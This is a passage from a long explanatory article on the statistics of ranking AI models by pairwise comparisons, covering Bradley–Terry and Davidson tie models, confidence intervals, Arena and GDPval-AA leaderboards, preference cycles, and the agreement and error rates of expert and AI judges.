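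That second reason has exceptions, because a company can alter a model behind the same name. LMSYS had been pooling votes for two versions of GPT-4. When the team separated them, the March 2023 version rated 1201 and the June version 1152, which implies that users would prefer the older one about 57% of the time. LMSYS was cautious about the cause, since the older version had left the site before several newer models arrived, and the visitors or their questions might also have changed. A fit that weights old and new votes equally can't detect such shifts. The chess method adapts to them, but Angelopoulos and colleagues note that its online score never converges, which they describe as both a benefit and a drawback.

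### Ties

The basic model has no room for ties. The usual fix, which both LMSYS and Artificial Analysis adopted, is to count a tie as half a win for each side. A more principled fix is the Davidson model (1970), which Huang and colleagues set out in full. It adds one parameter, ν, for how readily judges call a tie:

P(i wins) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

P(tie) = ν√(πᵢπⱼ) / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

If ν is 0, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. If ν is 0.5, two equal competitors each win 40% of the time and tie 20% of the time. Ties become rarer as the gap between competitors grows, which seems right, since judges should seldom call a tie between a good deliverable and a useless one. The ratio of wins to losses is still πᵢ/πⱼ.

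The ratings depend on how the method treats ties. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its GDPval comparisons with professionals, tied 14% and lost 26%. Davidson's model puts it 145 points above the professionals, with the tie parameter ν at 0.35. The gap is 123 points if ties count as half-wins and 182 if they count as full wins. The ordinary GPT-5.2 tied more often, and its results give a ν of 0.55, so a single value of ν doesn't quite fit both models.

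Counting ties as half-wins pulls ratings together because each tie is treated as evidence that the two sides are equal. It also means that a rating gap converts to an expected score that includes those half-wins, so a model with an expected score of 60% may win outright only half the time.

### How precise a rating is

A rating from 60 verdicts is partly luck, and the bootstrap is one way to measure how much. The evaluator draws 60 verdicts at random from the original 60, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator then refits the ratings, and repeats the draw and refit, say, 1,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of a model's ratings is its 95% confidence interval.

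Formulas can also give a similar answer without the repetition. For the three models, the standard formula puts A's lead over B at 138 points, give or take 135, and B's lead over C at 63, give or take 130. So 60 verdicts barely establish that A is better than B and leave the order of B and C open. The 20 direct comparisons of A and B alone would give a margin of error of about 165 points. The margin is narrower here because the fit also uses each model's comparisons with C as indirect evidence, which depends on the assumption that odds multiply.

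LMArena, as the arena was called for a time, has replaced the bootstrap with such a formula in its code. Artificial Analysis uses a "sandwich estimator", a formula designed to remain valid when the statistical model is not exactly right.

All of these intervals measure uncertainty from sampling verdicts, not error from judges rewarding the wrong thing. They are also too narrow if the evaluator treats several verdicts on the same task, such as GDPval's nine, as independent. Resampling whole tasks instead of single verdicts corrects for this.

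### Every model has to be linked to the others

Suppose judges compare A only with B, and C only with D. Their verdicts contain no information about whether A is better than C, so both ratings in either pair can be raised or lowered by the same amount without changing how well they fit the verdicts. To put all four on one scale, the evaluator needs at least one link between the pairs, such as a comparison of B with C.

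A single link between two groups of models may still not be enough to give finite ratings. If A and B beat C and D every time they meet, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between the two pairs widens, so the best estimate of the gap is infinite. The same happens with any model that has won every comparison. The estimates are finite only if, however the models are split into two groups, each group has at least one win or tie against the other.

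Angelopoulos and colleagues add a penalty for extreme strengths, so the fit has a single solution even with sparse data. An unbeaten model then gets a finite rating, but the size of its lead depends on the penalty the evaluator chose, since the verdicts only show that the lead is large.

GDPval has the simplest possible comparison network, in which each model's deliverable is compared only with the professional's. This directly measures how each model compares with professionals. But if two models both beat the professionals 85% of the time, one could still beat the other far more often than it loses, and Huang and colleagues warn that rankings from a single reference may depend heavily on which reference the evaluator picks.

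### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

The public arena began in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. By December 2023 it had collected about 130,000 votes on more than 40 models. It later became a company, LMArena, and was renamed Arena in January 2026. On 22 November 2026, its main text leaderboard listed 9,241,799 votes and 427 models (Arena, 2026).

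*Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a site where a visitor types any request and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for the better answer, and only then does the site reveal the models' names. The site has no fixed set of tasks, so a rating reflects whatever visitors ask.

The 427 models form 90,951 possible pairs, and many of those models were never on the site at the same time. Arena's software picks the pairs. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), public models usually have equal chances of appearing, but the site may show new and leading ones more often. A model enters the ranking once its rating has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes. Companies can test unreleased models under anonymous labels.

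Arena then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, with weights that offset the uneven choice of pairs. Bradley–Terry represents each AI model's strength as a single number, which is an approximation, so without weights the pairs compared most often would influence the fit most. If a single number did capture each model's strength exactly, uneven pairing would make some ratings less precise but would not bias them.

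The result in mid-November 2026 shows how to read such a table. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese summary of the rankings, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had entered in first place:

| Model | Rating | 95% margin | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1526 | ±10 | 4,273 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1522 | ±5 | 20,779 |
| Muse Wonder | 1511 | ±6 | 12,696 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 | ±6 | 15,793 |

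The margins and vote counts come from Arena. Gemini 4 Argon has about five times as many votes as Carbon and half the margin, because margins shrink roughly with the square root of the number of votes. The four-point gap between the two Gemini models corresponds to a 50.6% win rate.

Arena prints a "rank spread" next to each rank. The worst rank in the spread is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of this model's interval. Carbon's interval runs from 1516 to 1536. Argon's extends up to 1527 and Muse Wonder's to 1517, but Claude Opus 5.5's stops at 1513. Two models could be ahead of Carbon, so its spread is 1 to 3.

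Arena treats models with overlapping spreads as tied, which is cautious. For example, Carbon leads Muse Wonder by 15 points. If the errors are independent, the margin on that difference is about 12 (the square root of 10² + 6²), so the lead is probably real even though the intervals overlap.

Arena also publishes a version without ties, which drops the nearly a quarter of Carbon's votes where visitors saw no clear winner. Carbon's rating rises to 1550, and its lead over a Google model that ranks about ninth grows from 29 points to 36. The lead is smaller with ties included because each tie counts as half a win for both models, but the effect is modest here because the models are so close.

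### First place on GDPval-AA in November 2026

GDPval-AA applies the same statistics to professional work judged by AI. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first, with a rating of 1866 ± 26. Meta's Muse Wonder Full had 1857 ± 25, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 1856 ± 27.

The top two are nine points apart, so the expected win rate is

1 / (1 + 10^(−9/400)) = 51.3%

Combining the two margins as before gives a lead of 9 points, give or take about 36, which corresponds to a win rate between 46% and 56%. On these figures, the chance that Claude Opus 5.5 is the stronger of the two is only about two in three, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is almost as likely to be in second place as Muse Wonder Full.

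An evaluator would need about 5,800 independent verdicts from direct comparisons to distinguish a 51.3% win rate from 50%. Each model attempts each of the 220 tasks once, so any two models have only 220 pairs of deliverables to compare. Judging those pairs repeatedly would help less than one might expect, because the judges would be measuring the same work. For a firm choosing between these models, cost or speed is a better reason than a nine-point rating difference.

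### Why a 99% win rate over experts was an extrapolation

For part of 2026, GDPval-AA's scale had a human reference point. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) set human performance at 1000 and reported 1818 for Claude Fable 5, 1638 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1531 for GPT-5.5. The conversion formula then gives each model an expected score against experts:

| Model | Lead over human experts | Implied score |
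|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 818 | 99.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 638 | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 531 | 95.5% |

The 99% win rate against experts implied by the first row is calculated from a chain of assumed odds, not counted from comparisons. It would therefore be wrong to report that "Claude Fable 5 beats experts 99% of the time". An 818-point lead is equivalent to four steps of about 205 points, with each competitor beating the next one down 76% of the time. The odds at each step are 3.2 to 1, and multiplying the odds across all four steps gives 111 to 1. If the true rate at each step were 72%, the final odds would be only 44 to 1.

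Direct evidence is also likely to be limited when ratings are this far apart. Artificial Analysis currently pairs models broadly at first, then concentrates on pairs with similar ratings, because those comparisons provide the most information. When one side wins 99% of the time, a verdict provides about one twenty-fifth as much information about the gap as a verdict between equals. This is a sensible way to rank the leading models, but it means the estimated distance between the best model and the experts depends mostly on the formula.

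The formula is least trustworthy when competitors are far apart in strength. Over four steps, each with a 76% win rate, Thurstone's bell curve gives a final win rate of 99.8% and Bradley–Terry gives 99.1%. That leaves the experts an expected share of 0.2% or 0.9%, though the choice of curve makes almost no difference among close competitors. Both curves let the win rate approach 100%, but real comparisons probably have a maximum below that. If ties count as half-wins, ties on 2% of the tasks would give the experts a 1% share, more than under either curve, even if they never won.

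GPT-5.5's results provide a rough check on the implied scores. In OpenAI's own test, it won or tied against professionals 84.9% of the time, so its score with ties counted as half-wins was at most 84.9%. The GDPval-AA ratings imply 95.5%. A score of 84.9% corresponds to a lead of 300 points, but the June scale shows a lead of 531. Some of the difference may come from the AI judges or from the tools each tester gave the model. But the ratings imply a score of only 4.5% for experts, less than a third of their score in OpenAI's test, so the 99.1% for Claude Fable 5 is very likely too high as well.

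The ratings also moved without any change to the model. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a wiki article, records Claude Fable 5 at about 1756 in July. The implied odds against experts fell from 111 to 1 to about 78 to 1, but the implied score fell only from 99.1% to 98.7%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed how it samples comparisons and re-anchored the scale, and by November the scale was anchored to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash instead of human work. The November rating of 1866 therefore can't be compared with the June rating of 1818 or the old human mark of 1000.

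An evaluator could test the 99% figure directly, because a professional's deliverable exists for each of the 220 tasks. If the figure is right and the evaluator runs one blind comparison per task against Claude Fable 5's version, the professionals should win about two. If they won 20, their win rate would be about ten times what the ratings imply.

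## Checking whether a single ranking exists

Ratings rank all competitors in a single order, which cannot match judges' preferences if they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such a cycle is called an intransitivity, and even careful judges can produce one. A leaderboard that compares every model with a single baseline can also rank models in the wrong order, even without a cycle.

### How sensible judges produce a cycle

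Suppose three lawyers compare three legal memos. The first cares most about rigour and ranks them A, B, C. The second wants full coverage of the issues and ranks them B, C, A. The third wants something a client can read and ranks them C, A, B.

| Comparison | First lawyer | Second lawyer | Third lawyer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A wins 2 to 1 |
| B or C | B | B | C | B wins 2 to 1 |
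| C or A | A | C | C | C wins 2 to 1 |

Each lawyer ranks the memos consistently. The cycle appears only when the evaluator pools their verdicts, and hiring more lawyers with the same mix of priorities would not remove it. The Bradley–Terry model would give the three memos equal strengths and predict a 50% win rate for every pair, although one memo in each pair actually wins 67% of the time. With 3,000 lawyers, the confidence intervals around those equal ratings would be very narrow. Someone who saw only the ratings would conclude that the memos were interchangeable.

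A single judge can produce the same pattern. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge who considers rigour, vividness and richness, and prefers whichever response is better on at least two of them. From best to worst, the responses rank A, B, C on rigour, C, A, B on vividness, and B, C, A on richness. These are the same three orders that the lawyers chose, so A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

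Judges can also switch criteria from one pair to the next. A manager might compare three sales forecasts with errors of 10%, 14% and 18%, where each less accurate forecast is better presented. If two errors differ by less than five points, the manager picks the better-presented forecast, and otherwise the more accurate one. The 18% forecast then beats the 14% one, and the 14% forecast beats the 10% one, but the 10% forecast beats the 18% one. These choices form a cycle, even though the rule is reasonable for any one pair.

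The remaining cause is noise. A judge who tosses a coin for each of three pairs produces a cycle one time in four, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. Judges who can see a difference produce fewer. If the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly and each pair gets one verdict, the chance of a cycle depends on how far apart the three works are:

| How often A beats B, and B beats C | Chance of a cycle |
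|---|---|
| 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 22% |
| 76% | 10% |
| 90% | 2% |

We should therefore expect a few cycles among closely matched works. Collecting more verdicts on each pair will usually remove cycles caused by noise, but it will not remove the lawyers' cycle.

### When the order depends on the baseline

An evaluator who compares every model with one fixed baseline, as OpenAI does in GDPval, will never see a cycle, because the models don't meet each other. The resulting order can still be misleading. Suppose the quality of any piece of work has a true score out of 10, and judges always pick the higher-scoring one. A human and two AI models, A and B, do the same ten tasks:

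| Tasks | Human | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 to 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Mean score | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.8 |

Out of ten tasks, A beats the human on seven and B beats the human on six, so A ranks first on a leaderboard of win rates against the human, at 70% to 60%. But B's work is better than A's on nine of the ten tasks. Given the two win rates, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats B 61% of the time, while the actual rate is 10%.

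Each choice of baseline gives a different order:

| Baseline | Order by win rate against the baseline |
|---|---|
| Human | A (70%), B (60%), human |
| Model A | B (90%), A, human (30%) |
| Model B | B, human (40%), A (10%) |

B beats both A and the human, and A beats the human, so there is no cycle. Comparing every pair correctly puts B first, but it also ranks A above the human, even though A's work is worse on average. A wins seven times by one point and loses three times by four points, and a win rate counts all ten results equally. An employer who replaced the human with A would get slightly better work on seven tasks in ten and very poor work on the other three.

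Win rates ignore margins, so the evaluator has to ask for them separately, for example by letting judges choose between "slightly better" and "much better". This may make the basic verdict a little less reliable, at least with AI judges. In Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, the small model Llama-3.1-8B picked the correct answer in 74.2% of test pairs with two options and 70.0% with five. The stronger GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 90.5% to 89.5%.

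*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the choice of baseline affects the ranking of real models. The study took 20 models' answers to AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions on which an AI judge normally compares each model with GPT-4-Turbo, and used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline. Only four models kept the same rank with every baseline. On average, two baselines gave 61% of the models the same rank.

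These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because two nearly equal models that swap places both count as having moved. Xu and colleagues highlight a modest example in which GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tied when compared directly, but GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time and GPT-4-Turbo beat it 72% of the time. Those two win rates imply a gap of 33 Elo points. A gap that size would not matter much between a strong model and a weak one, but it is more than three times the gap between first and second place on GDPval-AA in November 2026.

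Their remedy is a round-robin, in which every model meets every other, followed by a Bradley–Terry fit. Correcting for answer length had already raised the rank correlation with the public Chatbot Arena from .814 to .950, and the round-robin raised it only to .964. A round-robin also needs many more comparisons, since 20 models form 190 pairs, against 19 comparisons with a fixed baseline. Xu and colleagues got almost the same ranking with fewer comparisons by matching each new model with opponents of similar strength. With this scheme, a model joining a leaderboard of 20 needs about five opponents.

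### How often cycles occur

The frequency of cycles depends heavily on the judge. In the AlpacaEval experiment, Xu and colleagues counted how often a judge's preferences among three models' answers to the same instruction were inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4.0% of instructions when the three models were far apart in quality and 8.5% when they were close. For the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% regardless of the gap in quality, not far below the 25% that coin tosses would give.

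Part of the cause was position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles on instructions where swapping the order of the answers changed none of its verdicts.

Most of these inconsistencies cancelled out over many instructions. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over the whole set, with each pair judged in both orders, they found no cycles among the 20 models. They found a few when each pair was judged in only one, randomly chosen order. A judge may therefore be inconsistent about individual pieces of work and still produce a consistent ranking of the models.

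The way the evaluator records verdicts matters as well. Wang and colleagues had AI judges compare answers to questions from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and showed them each pair in both orders. They combined the two readings in two ways. One was to take a plain verdict from each reading, so that contradictory verdicts became a tie. The other was to average the probabilities the judge gave to each verdict before deciding on a winner. The table shows the share of triples with inconsistent preferences when the judges wrote out their reasoning first:

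| Judge | Plain verdicts combined | Probabilities averaged first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.4% | 4.0% |

The judge and the answers were the same in both columns, so most of Llama's apparent incoherence came from discarding how strongly it preferred each answer. The definition of inconsistency also covers more than strict cycles. It includes cases where A beats B but both tie with C, and the plain-verdict method tends to produce many ties.

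Yu and colleagues' headline figure of 67.96% for the judge Qwen2.5-Max measures something different, the share of responses that belong to any group caught in a cycle. It looks far worse, but a few inconsistent verdicts can put many responses in such a group.

There is much less evidence on human judges. Wang and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Alexander Klimenko as showing that human preferences can be intransitive, but they note that there is no curated dataset of such preferences. People do disagree enough for a cycle like the lawyers' to be possible. Yu and colleagues note that AlpacaEval's human annotators agreed with each other only 65.7% of the time.

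GDPval's published scores can't show whether a single ranking of models exists for professional work. One judge's ranking cannot contain a cycle, but accountants or nurses as a group could still prefer model A's work to B's, B's to C's, and C's to A's.

### Testing a set of comparisons

An evaluator can check for cycles before publishing a ranking. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend a test that the statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith introduced in 1940. The evaluator takes a small set of works, compares every pair, and counts the triples that form a cycle. There is no need to inspect the triples one by one. If there are n works and work i wins sᵢ of its comparisons, the number of cycles is

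T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2

The first term is the number of triples. The second counts the triples in which one work beats both of the others, which are exactly the ones without a cycle. Dividing T by the largest number possible gives the coefficient of consistency:

ζ = 1 − T/T_max

For an odd number of works, T_max is n(n² − 1)/24, and for an even number it is n(n² − 4)/24. A ζ of 1 means there are no cycles.

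Suppose seven models are each compared once with every other model, and they finish with 6, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins. In 33 of the 35 triples, one model beats the other two. The remaining two triples are circular, so T is 2. The maximum T for seven models is 14, so ζ is 1 − 2/14, or about 0.86.

To interpret that number, the evaluator needs to know what random choices would produce. A judge choosing at random among seven models would produce 8.75 cycles on average, for a ζ of about 0.38. With three models, the same judge would get a perfect ζ of 1 three times out of four, so small sets can look consistent by luck.

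A better comparison is with judges who are noisy but do follow a single ranking. For each triple, the Bradley–Terry win probabilities p give the chance of a cycle as

p(AB)·p(BC)·p(CA) + p(BA)·p(CB)·p(AC)

Summing this probability over all triples gives the expected number of cycles. If each of the seven models beats the next one down 70% of the time, the expected number is 2.1, so the two observed cycles give no reason to doubt the ranking. Eight cycles would be a strong reason to doubt it. The evaluator can simulate a thousand sets of verdicts from the same probabilities to see how much the count varies by chance.

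The probabilities should come from the works under test, because an idealised scale can mislead. Pokharel and colleagues had three small AI models decide which of two homeless households, or of two emergency patients, should have priority. As the number of cases grew, the share of triples with cycles stayed about the same, whereas in their simulations of the Bradley–Terry model it fell towards zero. They conclude that the AI judges' noise does not follow that model.

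The conclusion doesn't follow. In the simulations, the cases are evenly spaced, so each new case makes the scale longer and most triples become easy to order. For the real data, the subsets are random draws from the same households and patients. A random triple from a random subset is also a random triple from the full set, so the share of cyclic triples would stay constant on average whatever caused the cycles.

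If the evaluator has many verdicts on each pair, a more direct test is whether all three majorities in a cycle are larger than chance would explain. A 12 to 8 majority could easily arise by chance. A 67% majority, like those among the lawyers, is unlikely to be due to chance only if there are at least about 35 verdicts on the pair.

The evaluator can also fit ratings to some of the verdicts and use those ratings to predict the rest. If the ratings predict worse than each pair's own win rate does, one number per model is not enough. Huang and colleagues ran this test on 20 models on MT-Bench, using GPT-5 and a smaller model, Prometheus, as judges. With both judges, the ratings predicted slightly better on average than the pairs' own win rates, although with GPT-5 two of the eight question categories showed other signs of a poor fit.

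Repeating the whole evaluation and getting the same ranking does not replace these tests. In the study of households and patients, the judge Qwen2.5-7B gave the most stable rankings from run to run on all four datasets, but it had the lowest ζ on three of them. Llama 3 8B had the highest ζ on all four. An evaluator choosing a judge by stability alone would therefore pick a different model from one choosing by ζ alone.

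### Choosing a remedy

The right response depends on what the tests show:

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| About as many cycles as noise predicts, but an unstable ranking | More comparisons |
| Few cycles, but the order changes with the baseline | Several baselines, or a round-robin |
| Too many cycles, which mostly disappear when judges consider one criterion at a time | A separate ranking for each criterion |
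| Too many cycles on any criterion | A partial ranking |

Pokharel and colleagues warn that more data cannot repair a low ζ. This is true of comparing more pairs, since the new verdicts will be as inconsistent as the old ones. Repeated verdicts on the same pair can still help if the cause is noise, because a majority of nine is more reliable than a single verdict. But repeats add little if they come from an AI judge set to give nearly the same answer every time, so the extra verdicts should come from different judges or different tasks.

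Judging each criterion separately would resolve the lawyers' cycle. If all three lawyers agree on which memo is most rigorous, which is most complete and which is easiest to read, the evaluator can publish three rankings and let the reader choose. However, judges would have to answer three questions per pair, and there would be no overall winner.

A partial ranking orders the works only where the verdicts support an order. In the seven-model example, the top three models each beat every model below them, and both cycles fall among the bottom four. An accurate table would list first, second and third place, then a group of four sharing fourth. Yu and colleagues find such groups with a standard algorithm that collects works linked in both directions by chains of preferences. In a large set with noisy verdicts, one group can include most of the works, so it is best to collect enough verdicts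 on each pair before looking for groups.

### Are cycles errors or real preferences?

Some researchers treat cycles as mistakes and remove them. Huang and colleagues gave the 20 models each MT-Bench question in its original wording and in four paraphrases. They counted the cycles among the models for each version and built the final ranking from the half of the versions with the fewest cycles. They then measured its distance from Chatbot Arena's ranking on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (reversed). Filtering reduced the average distance from .068 to .056 with GPT-5 as the judge, and from .083 to .070 with Prometheus.

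The gain from filtering varied by type of question. With GPT-5, filtering halved the distance on questions about extracting information from text, but increased it from .044 to .061 on humanities questions. Readers may want different things from a humanities answer, so the filter could be discarding genuine disagreement. This is only a hint, because the humanities result hardly changed with Prometheus.

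Yu and colleagues apply the same idea to training. They removed the comparisons responsible for cycles, about a fifth of the total, from the data used to train a small AI judge. The share of responses involved in cycles fell from 64.3% to 50.5% on average, but agreement with human annotators rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. If cycles were mainly errors about what people prefer, removing so many of them should have raised agreement more.

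A judge can also become more accurate and less consistent at the same time. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote out its reasoning before choosing, the share of cases in which it picked the answer that humans unanimously preferred rose from 76.5% to 80.0%, but its rate of inconsistent triples also rose, from 2.3% to 4.0%. Conversely, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a judge with a steady bias can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. For example, a judge who always picks the longer document will never produce a cycle.

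Other researchers want statistical models that can represent cycles, for example by giving each competitor several numbers instead of one. Wang and colleagues lean towards treating consistency as a sign of a capable judge, but accept that a fully general account of preferences must allow for cycles. They tested two scoring methods that can represent cycles because they compare the whole spread of scores an AI judge might give each answer, much as some sets of dice can beat each other in a circle. Inconsistent triples made up at most 0.6% of the results, so a more complicated model would have had almost nothing to capture on those questions.

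When AI models are ranked on chat questions, the evidence suggests that most cycles are noise or a weakness of the judge. They are rarer with stronger judges, cluster among closely matched models, and largely disappear in the averages. Assuming the same about professional work would be risky, because a client, a partner and a regulator may each want something different from the same memo. If a cycle in such work persists after enough verdicts, deleting the verdicts that cause it would produce a consistent ranking that none of the three would agree with. Huang and colleagues describe the result in such cases as only the closest approximation to the judges' preferences that a single order allows. A firm that knows it wants rigour would do better to use the first lawyer's ranking instead.

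## Choosing the judges: experts, the public or other models

An evaluator can ask experts in the occupation, members of the public or AI models to do the judging, and the choice often depends on cost. Patwardhan and colleagues found that a GDPval expert judging a task for the first time needed 109 minutes on average, which comes to $86 at the occupation's median wage. A professional took 404 minutes, or $361, to produce the deliverable, about four times the cost of judging it.

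At $86 each, the 1,980 comparisons behind one model's score would cost about $170,000. Experts get faster once they know a task, which lowers the cost, but people with 14 years of experience usually earn more than the median wage.

| Judge | Cost per comparison | Main strength | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert in the occupation | Roughly $86 | Can tell whether the work would do its job | Disagrees with other experts, may recognise AI work |
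| Member of the public | Nothing, if visitors volunteer | Knows what they wanted when they typed the request | Often can't check specialist content, may reward length and formatting |
| AI model | Computing fees | Can judge thousands of pairs | Position bias, self-preference, files it can't open |

### Where public votes differ

Someone who asks a public arena for a tax memo because they don't know tax law can tell which of two memos is clearer, but probably not which is right. A tax lawyer can check the law but has to guess what the person wanted, so the two could disagree even if both judge carefully.

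Members of the public also disagree with each other about which models are better. On Hugging Face's *HUMAINE*, a leaderboard that breaks down users' preferences by demographic group, age was the largest source of disagreement. A site with mostly young visitors may therefore rank models differently from one with older visitors, even if both collect many votes.

Rankings from public votes and from professional tasks can differ widely. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's public text ranking, 19 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. On GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first and Gemini 4 Carbon fourteenth, 133 points behind. The Arena ratings imply that Gemini 4 Carbon would win 53% of comparisons between the two, while the GDPval-AA ratings imply 32%.

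GDPval-AA uses AI models as judges, and its tasks require finished files instead of chat answers, so the two leaderboards don't show that the public prefers Carbon and experts prefer Claude. To isolate the effect of the judges, an evaluator would have to show the same deliverables to the public and to experts, which neither leaderboard does.

Hugging Face's *AutoBench Run 4* used a jury of AI models to rank other models. The jury's ranking had a correlation of 77% with the public arena and 87% with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark scores. AI judges may therefore agree more with conventional tests than with public taste, although the project calculated both figures itself.

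### How often experts agree

Inter-rater agreement is how often two judges of the same comparison reach the same verdict. GDPval's version gives partial credit. A verdict H is 1 if the judge prefers the AI system's deliverable, 0 if the judge prefers the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two judges,

agreement = mean of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Patwardhan and colleagues measured agreement between judges by scoring identical verdicts 1, opposite verdicts 0, and a tie against a win or a loss 0.5. Average agreement was 70.8% between experts and 65.7% between experts and OpenAI's automated grader, which is based on GPT-5.

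The second figure leaves out 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not handle them reliably. The grader has no internet access, runs only Python code and is poor at processing sounds other than speech. It also lacks some fonts, so some of the professionals' documents display differently than they would on an ordinary computer, which could count against the professionals.

Agreement of 71% is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing would achieve at least 50%. Two people tossing coins agree half the time. If they choose at random among win, tie and loss, the partial credit raises their score to 56%. A judge who called every comparison a tie without looking at the work would score 57% against an expert who calls a tie one time in seven.

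Chance agreement is higher still when one side usually wins. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its GDPval comparisons. Two judges who each picked the professional 87.5% of the time without looking at the work would agree on 78% of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on the weakest models, and they attribute this to those models' work being easier to tell from a human's. That is probably right, but lopsided results would raise agreement anyway.

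Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance agreement is 50%, κ is 0.42 between two experts and 0.31 between an expert and the automated grader. Two experts agree 21 percentage points more often than chance, and the grader's margin over chance is about a quarter smaller. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the grader as only 5% below the experts. They did not report κ because their verdicts are ordered (a tie lies between a win and a loss), although a weighted version of κ exists for ordered verdicts.

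Agreement scores cannot distinguish mistakes from differences of taste. Suppose two sales directors compare forecasts and choose different ones because one wants a single page and the other wants every assumption spelled out. Both are right about what they need, but the agreement score falls by the same amount as it would if one of them had missed a wrong total.

An evaluator could use the written justifications that OpenAI collected to show each judge the other's reasons, then ask for a second verdict. A director who had overlooked the error in the total would probably switch, while one who wanted a single page would not.

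### What judges' errors do to a win rate

Suppose every comparison has a correct answer and each judge gets it wrong with probability e, independently of the other judge. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.71

The solution below one half is e = 0.176, so each judge errs about 17.6% of the time. Now let p be the share of comparisons in which the AI system's work is really better. The observed win rate w includes the real wins that judges recognise and the real losses that they mistake for wins:

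w = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

Rearranging gives

p = (w − e) / (1 − 2e)

For the 74% that GPT-5.2 Pro scored on GDPval, p is (0.74 − 0.176) / 0.648, or about 87%. Random errors pull every score towards 50%, because the side that deserves more wins has more of them that judges can wrongly give to the other side. Collecting more verdicts narrows the margin of error around 74% but does not move the result towards 87%.

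The same formula gives impossible answers for other GDPval scores:

| Model | Observed score | Implied score without errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | Below 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | Above 100% |

If judges err 17.6% of the time, no model can score above 82.4% or below 17.6%. GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o both fall outside that range, so at least one assumption must be wrong.

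The single error rate is the most likely cause. Experts rarely mistake a useless deliverable for a good one, so they should make fewer errors on GPT-4o's work than on work close in quality to the professional's. The 71% is also an average from 2025, and OpenAI has not said who judged GPT-5.5. Ties are another problem because the formula doesn't account for them, and most of the later scores count them as successes.

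The judges' errors may also not be independent. Suppose both judges choose wrongly on one comparison in ten because of an attractive cover, and err independently on the rest. They could still agree 71% of the time, but each would be wrong on 28% of comparisons instead of the 17.6% implied by full independence. If the attractive covers are mostly on the AI system's work, the observed win rate is too high, and the formula would push it further in the wrong direction.

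If the experts disagree only because their tastes differ, the 74% figure needs no correction. It is the share of experts who prefer the AI system's work, averaged across all pairs. That makes it the chance that a randomly chosen expert would prefer the AI system's work, which may be what an employer wants to know.

The 87% figure is best read as an illustration of how much noise could matter, not as GPT-5.2 Pro's true score. Taking the majority verdict of several judges on each pair reduces noise more directly. If each judge errs independently 17.6% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 8.2% of the time and a majority of five 4.1%. The improvement would be much smaller if the judges shared a bias.

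The review of GPT-5's losses provides a check on the 71% agreement between experts. In that review, 23% of the second experts' ratings favoured GPT-5. If two experts disagree on 29% of comparisons, then in about 14.5% the first picks the professional and the second picks GPT-5. GPT-5 failed to win about 61% of its comparisons, so the second expert would be expected to favour it in about 24% of those (14.5 divided by 61). Patwardhan and colleagues also note that the two results roughly match. The match supports the agreement figure but can't show whether the experts disagreed through error or taste.

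### Estimating each judge's reliability

Judges differ in skill, and the Bradley–Terry model treats their verdicts as equally trustworthy. Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2013 for work by online crowds, gives each judge k a quality ηₖ (the Greek letter eta). If p is the Bradley–Terry probability that work i beats work j, the probability that judge k picks i is

P = ηₖp + (1 − ηₖ)(1 − p)

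With probability ηₖ the judge reports the verdict that the model would produce, and otherwise the judge reports the opposite. Qian and colleagues describe this equivalently as a mixture of a skilled judge and a random one. When p is 90%, judges of different quality behave as follows:

| Judge's quality η | Chance of picking the stronger work |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 0.95 | 86% |
| 0.6 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
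| 0.1 | 18% |

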